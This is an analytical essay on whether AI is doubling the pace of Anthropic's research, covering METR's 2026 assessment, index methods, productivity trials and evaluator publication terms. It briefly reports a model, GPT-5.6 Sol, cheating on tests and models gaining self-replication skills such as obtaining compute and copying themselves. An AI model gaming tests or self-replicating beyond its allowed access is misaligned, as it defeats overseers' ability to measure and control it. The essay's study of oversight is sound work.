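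Anthropic was less sure of this verdict than of its earlier ones. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment", and ai.rud.is attributes this to the saturation of Anthropic's best task-based tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still called the document a moderately positive surprise because it disclosed much that Anthropic could have kept to itself, provided that the company hadn't silently left out the worst.

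METR received a private version with more detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, so their figures are based on Anthropic's own test results.

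Anthropic published further estimates while METR was at work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from around the end of September. The card for a model in its smaller Haiku line gave about 1.7. Both figures were higher than some outsiders had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

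In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 5 November METR published its review of the August report and a separate assessment estimating the pace of progress as of October. In the review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

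METR's conclusion was much closer to Anthropic's private report than to its public one. Anthropic had written privately that it was plausible the company exceeded a factor of 2, and METR concluded that it was plausible the company had crossed a threshold set at 2.

### How the index scores a model

Much of the published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average of a model's benchmark results would not work as a score, because models take different tests, and a test that every new model passes no longer shows which is more capable.

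The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. In a standard form of the method, a model's chance of solving a problem is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

*θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the problem's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. When the model's ability equals the problem's difficulty, the chance of solving it is one half. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. In the index, difficulty is estimated from which models succeed.

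A model can get a score without taking every test. If one model took only a mathematics test and another only a coding test, a third model that took both links the two. An unofficial guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly the company's own, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so nobody can directly compare scores on Anthropic's version with those on Epoch AI's.

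### From scores to an acceleration factor

To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores of its leading models against time and fits a line with a bend in it. If the line rises by *r*₁ points a year before the bend and *r*₂ points a year after it, then:

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line through eight earlier models, up to Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. A rate 1.9 times as fast would be about 25.8 points a year. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most of the company's staff got access to it, which puts internal and public models on the same timeline.

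Fitting a line with a bend can make a single jump look like a lasting change of pace. Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old line, roughly five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, which Anthropic considered within the normal error. If Mythos Preview was a one-off and progress then returned to the old rate, the year containing the jump would show a gain of 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate, although the underlying pace had not changed.

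Mowshowitz thinks this reading is valid for the public models but not for the internal ones, which continued above the old trend. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from the Haiku card's 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. Outsiders who track only released models could therefore have been less concerned than Anthropic without any error in their analysis.

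The line with one bend is also only one possible description of the trend. In its own study of acceleration, Epoch AI compared seven:

- a straight line, on which the factor is always exactly 1
- separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models
- a line that may bend once, if the improvement in fit justifies the extra complexity
- four kinds of smooth curve, including an exponential

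If progress follows a smooth curve and keeps getting faster, the acceleration factor depends on which dates the evaluator compares, and it will be higher next year. If it follows a line with a bend, it sped up once and has since continued at a new steady rate. Both descriptions may fit a few years of data well and still give very different forecasts.

### What METR estimated

METR's main analysis of the index found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

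METR got factors from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters so much because an index point has no natural size, so solving the same problems can count as more or less progress. Suppose a year's progress lets models solve a set of hard problems worth 25.8 points. If those problems are closer together in difficulty, and each point should count as only 0.6, the gain shrinks to 15.5 points and the factor to about 1.1. If they are further apart, and each point should count as 1.5, the factor rises to about 2.9.

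Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would be inflated and a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth, while the second is a reason to keep 1.9.

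| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, main analysis of the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, overall judgement for October | around 2 |

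METR's overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and most but not all of its team agreed with it. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. METR also relied on evidence outside the index, most of which Anthropic redacted. Readers can therefore check why METR thinks the index has accelerated, but not why it settled on 2 when its alternative analyses give figures as low as 1.1.

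### When 1.97 is less than 2

METR calculated the 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report. METR suggested that describing the result as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

The criticism is fair because "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.1, and a reader would react very differently to those numbers. The answer "unlikely" in Anthropic's February survey had the same weakness. In August the company had a central estimate and could have published it with a range.

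The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far too small for these methods to detect. On the index, where the old rate was 13.6 points a year, it comes to 0.4 points over a year. Anthropic treated a one-point deviation in Opus 4.7's score as normal error.

Even with METR's estimate of 1.9, there is a good chance that the true factor is above 2. If the part of the interval above 1.9 follows half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that chance is about 40 percent, before allowing for errors that the interval omits. A factor above 2 is therefore plausible but less likely than not, so readers can reach different answers depending on which standard they apply.

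Anthropic's defence is that a company has to apply its threshold somehow, and its best estimate was below the threshold. It also believed that this estimate was probably too high, which is a legitimate reason not to round up. But that belief only supports saying that the threshold had probably not been reached yet, and Anthropic said it had not been reached without including that uncertainty.

### Which past to compare with

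Whether the pace of progress doubled also depends on which earlier period counts as normal. METR used the nineteen months from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra describes the comparison as being with the previous twelve months, and AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The choice would hardly matter for an index that rose steadily until October 2025, but METR warns that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

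A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. If the index had risen at 16 points a year for the first ten months and 11 points a year for the next nine, it would still have averaged 13.6 points a year over the whole period.

| Comparison period | Old rate (points a year) | Factor if the new rate is 25.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The fast ten months | 16 | 1.6 |
| All nineteen months | 13.6 | 1.9 |
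| The slow nine months | 11 | 2.3 |

Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. In this example, that rate would be 16 points a year, if ten months is long enough to count as sustained, and the current pace would be well short of double that. Against a twelve-month baseline, which consists mostly of the slow stretch, the current pace would be more than double.

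Sceptics can go further and treat much of the recent rise as catching up. In the invented history, the slow nine months left the index about 4 points below where the faster pace would have put it. If Anthropic made up those 4 points in the following year, the remaining 22 or so of that year's 25.8 points would still be 1.4 times the faster pace, so catching up would explain only part of the acceleration in this example.

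The choice of reference period could also hide some acceleration. AI tools were already helping programmers in 2025, and METR's time horizons grew faster that year than in 2024. If AI had already raised the pace during METR's reference period, a comparison with earlier years would give a factor above 1.9. Anthropic has the internal scores needed to calculate the factor for several periods.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

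A company can also progress faster because it has more computing power or more staff. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

METR presents the 80 percent figure as a substantially uncertain judgement rather than a measurement. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

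The share matters because Anthropic's policy also compares the current pace with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. If acceleration means the extra pace above the old rate, *F* is the acceleration factor and *s* is the share of the extra pace due to AI, then progress is faster than it would be without AI by a factor of:

$$\frac{F}{1 + (1 - s)(F - 1)}$$

With a factor of 2 and a share of 80 percent, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The table shows the same calculation for the range of factors that would not have surprised METR.

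| Pace compared with the old rate | If AI causes all of the extra pace | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase in pace, research would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is a better argument for Anthropic's "not yet" than the rounding. Benzinga reports the company as saying that research was not twice as fast as it would be without AI, which suggests that Anthropic was making this comparison in August. METR's headline figure compares the present with the past, so the two numbers near 2 may measure different things.

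The table would not lower the private estimate of just below 2, however, if that estimate already excluded the effects of hiring and other causes. The share due to AI is also probably rising, since METR thought other factors mattered more in late 2025 than a year later.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

The August statement was about Anthropic's "research". Like the February wording of the threshold, this could mean either the staff's work or the models' progress, which speeds up much less than the staff's work.

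Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used a figure published by Anthropic to estimate how much AI had sped up its staff. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But under several standard economic models, Kwa found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. This assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code than people do. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

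Cotra works in the other direction, estimating how much faster staff would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Algorithmic progress would need to be two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power again count equally, that requires about four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

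Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal emoji polls on Slack. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, which is reasonable given Anthropic's earlier surveys. The closeness of ten and twelve adds little support, since Cotra's estimate could easily have been half or twice as large.

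If Kwa or Cotra is even roughly right, "not yet by a factor of 2" was badly misleading about how fast people at Anthropic worked, though it was close to METR's own number for how fast Anthropic's models improved. A clearer statement would have given both speeds.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, alongside measures of human oversight and the use of computing power. That share would help outsiders follow automation, but it can't replace an estimate of the pace of research. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while its researchers wait just as long as before for training runs to finish.

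### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold by November?

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR had found that the pace had doubled and thought AI was the main reason. Cotra reads the policy as requiring only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, which would make 80 percent more than enough.

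The argument is strongest on what Anthropic should expect, since expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz, although Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. A company whose speedup is 1.9 times and rising, with no visible obstacle, would need a good reason not to expect a doubling fairly soon.

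Cotra's argument is weaker on what Anthropic had observed. METR's figure of "around 2" is compatible with 1.3, and the reference period may not be the fastest sustained one. Cotra's summary of the policy also leaves out the comparison with progress without AI, which gives 1.7 on METR's central figures. Given these objections, it was reasonable to say in November that the threshold had probably not been crossed, judging by observation alone, but not to rule out that it had.

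Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, did not dispute METR's findings. According to Brinsa, who relies on AP's report of McCandlish's post, he wrote that AI was making Anthropic's research faster but that the size of the effect was hard to pin down. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The uncertainty is real, but if nobody can say exactly how large the speedup is, the August verdict was too strong in stating flatly that it is below 2.

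Anthropic's statement to investors is harder to interpret. A company selling shares can be sued for failing to disclose a serious risk, so it has reason to warn early, and "may imminently meet" is the sort of phrase such caution produces. But a company reporting on its own safety policy has the opposite incentive, because crossing a threshold brings extra duties and unwelcome attention.

The change from "not yet" to "may imminently" took less than twelve weeks. Some of it may reflect real progress, since METR's October figures include newer models than the August report did. But Anthropic had already written in the nonpublic version of its August report that it might be over the threshold. The warning investors received in November was closer to that private assessment than anything in the company's public risk report.

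## In which cases have outsiders agreed with the developer, or been less impressed?

Outsiders don't always take a more alarming view than the developer, though METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace was higher than the company's August statement had suggested. METR found little risk of automated research from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for Claude Opus 4.6 while criticising the evidence. Some outsiders also think AI is less useful than the developers' staff believe.

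### Claude Opus 5.5

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic rated the model's AI research ability as equal to or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1. It concluded that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for its researchers and engineers, and that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It added that external testing was consistent with this.

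In its own summary, published the same day, METR (2026) asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its evidence included five tasks, which it ran over ten working days. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning using arguments that people had rated.

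METR's questions resemble Anthropic's, but they contain no number, and METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. So "consistent" means that the outside tests found nothing that contradicted Anthropic's verdict, not that METR had checked whether the pace had doubled, which five tasks could not have shown.

METR was more explicit about a model that was probably stronger than Opus 5.5. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's earlier general-release model, on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the NanoGPT task and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. If that is right, Opus 5.5 almost certainly couldn't either, and METR and Anthropic agreed on this point.

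The agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic judges itself strictly, because full automation was still far enough off that even a lenient evaluator would have said it hadn't been reached. The pace of research was much closer to the threshold, and METR's view of it depended on how much internal information it had. METR advises readers of the Mythos 5.2 summary to rely on its later assessment, which drew on far more of that information and put Anthropic's pace at around twice the old rate.

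Even that figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's September statement, which covered only sustained acceleration due to AI. On METR's central figures, AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so the two documents conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reports less effect from AI on AI research than Anthropic does. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration", and finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. On this account, Argon reached neither of Google's research thresholds, because one requires substantially faster progress and the other requires full automation of a team's work.

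Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Google's 88 percent counts the code changes that involve a person but leaves out how long the person spends on them, so it is consistent with very different speedups. Suppose a team makes 100 code changes, each of which used to take a person one hour. If 12 now need nobody and the other 88 still take an hour each, the team works about 1.14 times as fast. If those 88 need only ten minutes of steering each, it works nearly seven times as fast.

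The steady index is better evidence, since it measures the result of all this work. But Google explained away the one score that broke the pattern. Its explanation may be correct, but nobody outside Google has published a check on Argon comparable to METR's at Anthropic, where METR examined data on training compute before ruling out faster compute growth as the cause of a similar rise.

The safety report has subsections on independent external testing for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but none in its assessment of AI research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's model evaluations and includes no Gemini model, though it also omits METR's work on the Mythos models. METR studied Google's internal models in its pilot of February and March 2026, seven months before the Argon report. It has also measured time horizons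 for public Gemini models, but these measure what a model can do on a test and do not measure the pace of research inside the company.

Google's own leadership soon gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

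Both statements could be true. A company can release models more often without their abilities growing any faster. AI could also be doing much of the research while other sources of progress slow down, so that the overall trend stays steady. In that case Google's acceleration threshold would not be crossed, because it compares the current pace of progress with the past pace, but an outsider worried about dependence on AI researchers would not be reassured.

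The less comfortable possibility is that Google describes the same facts differently to safety readers and to the public. Telling which explanation is right would require the dated index scores and the amount of computing power behind each model. Google has not shared these with an outsider, so there is no outside judgement to compare with its verdict on AI research.

### Measurements without verdicts

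The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a different role from METR's. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of testing in areas that matter for national security and public safety, and AISI presents it as a source of data for governments, industry and the public. AISI reports that the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent. Success on its tests of self-replication skills, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model to a new machine, rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

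These are measurements, and the institute leaves developers to apply their own thresholds. When the government set up the institute, it said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the goal was not to designate any particular system as safe. The public often gets the institute's detailed findings on individual models from the developer. OpenAI, for example, published the institute's results on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in its system card, next to OpenAI's verdict that Sol was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

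The institute gave no verdict, so it neither agreed nor disagreed with the developer. A 60 percent success rate on replication tests could support either side. A developer can point out that the tests are simplified and that an AI system on the open internet would face defenders. An outsider can answer that the system already has the separate skills and someone could combine them. The institute's measurements narrow the dispute to whether those skills would be enough outside the tests, but they don't settle it.

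This practice has an advantage because the institute depends on developers for early access to models, and it can be useful to a company by publishing measurements without endorsing the company. But the practice also means that one of the best-informed outside evaluators adds almost nothing to a count of how often outsiders agree with developers.

### Caution without a verdict

Developers have sometimes acted as if a model might have crossed a threshold without concluding that it had. The clearest case for autonomy began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. As thezvi reported, Anthropic expected to treat future models as if they needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards for autonomy. Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not first have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

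Anthropic kept that commitment with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had ruled out that the model crossed the entry-level research threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first described the commitment as covering "all future models" above Opus 4.5's level. According to the changelog, Anthropic later corrected this to "all future frontier models", which matches the original wording. The word "frontier" could exempt a small, cheap model that is more capable than Opus 4.5.

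Developers have gone further in other areas. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, although it had not definitively determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. Both companies added protections that affected what users could do.

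For AI research, the precaution was a risk report. A cheap precaution is worth taking even when the chance of needing it is small. Suppose that lacking a needed precaution would cost $10 billion, a risk report costs $1 million, and halting development costs $1 billion. Writing the report is then worthwhile if there is a 0.01 percent chance that it is needed, while halting is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 9 percent.

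A company can therefore write the report and deny that the threshold has been crossed without contradicting itself. Anthropic's decision shows that it took its uncertainty seriously, and the report gave outsiders an argument to examine instead of only a yes or no. The decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when caution had serious drawbacks for the company. Because Anthropic then dropped the entry-level threshold, no one can observe how it would have behaved if a later model had clearly crossed it.

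### Programmers who felt faster

Outsiders have also produced evidence that AI helps less than its users think. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, most about two hours long, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

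The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The table converts the results of both trials into speeds, where 1 means no change.

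| Result | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, forecast beforehand | 24% less | 1.32 |
| First trial, belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| First trial, measured | 19% more (2% to 39% more) | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | 1.04 |

Taken at face value, the second trial suggests a modest gain that might be zero, but METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

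For example, if AI halves the time a programmer needs for four of ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20 percent overall. If the programmer withholds those four tasks, the trial will measure no saving. People withhold more tasks as the tools improve, so this design becomes less reliable as the savings grow.

The first trial used tools from early 2025, so it is now weak evidence of how much AI speeds people up. The gap it found between programmers' estimated and measured speed is still relevant, because AI developers still use staff estimates as evidence. The programmers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees made the same error when they reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, the actual gain would be about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether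 the error is still that large, and 16 people working on code they knew unusually well are a weak basis for a correction.

METR has continued to collect self-reports. In its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to be sceptical of the size of that gain.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design that avoids both problems. Bravansky and Mahamud asked every participant to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to decline, and the researchers measured the script's running time instead of relying on participants' impressions.

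People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain for models released about four months apart, and it suggests that outside trials don't always find less than developers report. However, the result comes from a pilot, and the task had a clear numerical goal.

Speed to the same result can also rise much more than the quality of the final result, if most of the improvement on such a task comes in the first few hours. Suppose the Opus group made the script five times faster in eight hours, and the Fable group did the same in 4.4 hours but reached only 5.5 times by the end of the day. The Fable group would have reached the same result 1.8 times as fast, but its final script would be only 10 percent better. Whether that matters depends on whether a laboratory wants more finished jobs or better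 ones.

### Checkable work and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. If so, high scores on verifiable tasks overstate progress on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities.

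METR's results partly support Kapoor and colleagues. Its researchers limited their praise of Mythos 5.2 to verifiable tasks, and in November they found that models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An earlier METR analysis of nine benchmarks, in areas including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, found rates of improvement broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling time. That is evidence against the idea that progress is confined to software, but it doesn't address Kapoor and colleagues' argument, because those benchmarks have scores too.

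The argument is stronger for the economy than for an AI company. A hospital or law firm has to change its rules, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes before it can hand much work to AI. Anthropic's researchers build the tools they use and can change how they work within days. Much AI research also produces a number, such as a model's loss or a script's running time, so more of it can be checked than in most professions.

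The open-ended part is deciding which of those numbers are worth improving. If AI does the checkable work almost instantly but people's decisions still take a fifth of the time the research used to take, research can become at most five times as fast, however high the benchmark scores go. A company could then just reach the fivefold speedup that OpenAI lists as a sign of its Critical level, which is far more than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. An outsider could therefore accept everything Kapoor and colleagues say about open-ended work and still conclude that Anthropic is about to cross its threshold.

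## How do access and publication terms shape the disagreement the public sees?

Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version of its August 2026 risk report than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Readers had only the more confident version until November, when they learned of the difference through METR's work. Brinsa centred a commentary on this difference.

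An evaluator's access limits which disagreements it can find, and its agreement with the developer limits what it can publish. METR, for example, found the miscounted answer in Anthropic's February staff survey only by corresponding with the company. Publication terms have varied much more than access, and they have changed quickly.

### What developers could block

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it reported that their review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight.

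OpenAI's right to approve publication covered the most important part of the report, the six-month verdict, because that verdict relied on OpenAI's private assurances. METR could have published the model's time horizon without OpenAI's consent, because it was free to publish anything that needed only the access the public now had. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the verdict and left the public with a measurement but no outside judgement of what it meant.

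Anthropic had even broader power over METR's reviews of the company's February and August 2026 risk reports. It could veto an entire review, even if it contained nothing confidential. It vetoed neither review and redacted nothing. In the August case, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and clarity and improved part of their method during Anthropic's publication review, but changed none of their conclusions.

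A report can leave readers short of evidence even without redactions, because a company can leave evidence out of the report entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report, although the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Anthropic's separate report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was easier to judge in this respect because METR (2026) read the unredacted version and described Anthropic's redactions in its review.

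The four companies in METR's February and March 2026 pilot could not veto the final public report. But each could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that it had removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers where.

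| METR's work | What the developer could do | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Withhold approval of anything that relied on non-public information | Nothing that changed conclusions or tone |
| Four-company pilot (February to March 2026) | Leave silently, or redact its own information | Some supporting details, mostly unmarked |
| Review of Anthropic's February report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
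| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed (November 2026) | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing when it could have stopped publication, and removed the most in November, when its formal powers were narrower. This is most likely because METR had far more to reveal in November. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document, while the November team saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power Anthropic used for each, and forecasts for a future model. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of how secretive a developer is.

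Vetoes and silent exits could distort the public record even if companies seldom used them. Suppose an evaluator finishes ten assessments, agreeing with the developer in seven and disagreeing in three. If developers block publication of two of the three disagreements, the public sees agreement in seven of eight cases, or 88 percent, when the true figure is 70 percent. This is conjecture, since no blocked METR review has come to light, but outsiders would have trouble noticing a blocked review or a company's silent exit from the pilot.

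### What METR and Anthropic promised in October 2026

On 14 October 2026 METR published its approach to risk assessment, including its terms for transparency. Under these terms, the developer may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose whether the developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR applied the terms to its November review of Anthropic's August report.

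In the pilot, readers couldn't tell whether a passage without a note was complete or METR had cut something it considered unimportant. Under the October terms, METR can say when a conclusion relies on evidence the reader can't see. A developer can still hide the reasons for a disagreement, but has a much harder time hiding that the disagreement exists. In November, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

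Anthropic published its side the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and said it was in early talks with more.

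Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Three weeks later, readers got METR's conclusions but not most of its best evidence, which will have disappointed anyone who expected both. Anthropic had kept its promise that METR would publish its results, and had said in advance that it would protect training and computing information.

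The company also said that an independent evaluator should, among other things, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is hard for METR to meet because, as it acknowledges, the free access and tokens (units of model use) it gets from companies also support its research and engineering. An organisation that studies frontier models can hardly avoid some operational dependence on the few companies that make them.

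### Disputes settled in draft

Developers usually see an evaluator's criticism before the public does, and both can then correct their documents. In the pilot that led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), both Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions. The published review supported Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk, but readers can't tell how far apart the two organisations were at the start.

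Exchanges between developers and evaluators before publication often make the documents more accurate. Two days before METR sent OpenAI its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model METR was testing. METR reported only results it had collected after the warning, except for those it labelled as coming from an early version. In the pilot, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. If an evaluator refused such corrections, the public would see more disagreements, but some would come from the evaluator's mistakes.

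A record of which side changed its position helps readers judge whether a developer was lenient. If a developer rates a risk "very low", hears the evaluator's objections and publishes "low", the public sees agreement, and the developer looks stricter than it first was. If the evaluator instead drops an objection under pressure, the public sees the same agreement, but the reason for it is much worse.

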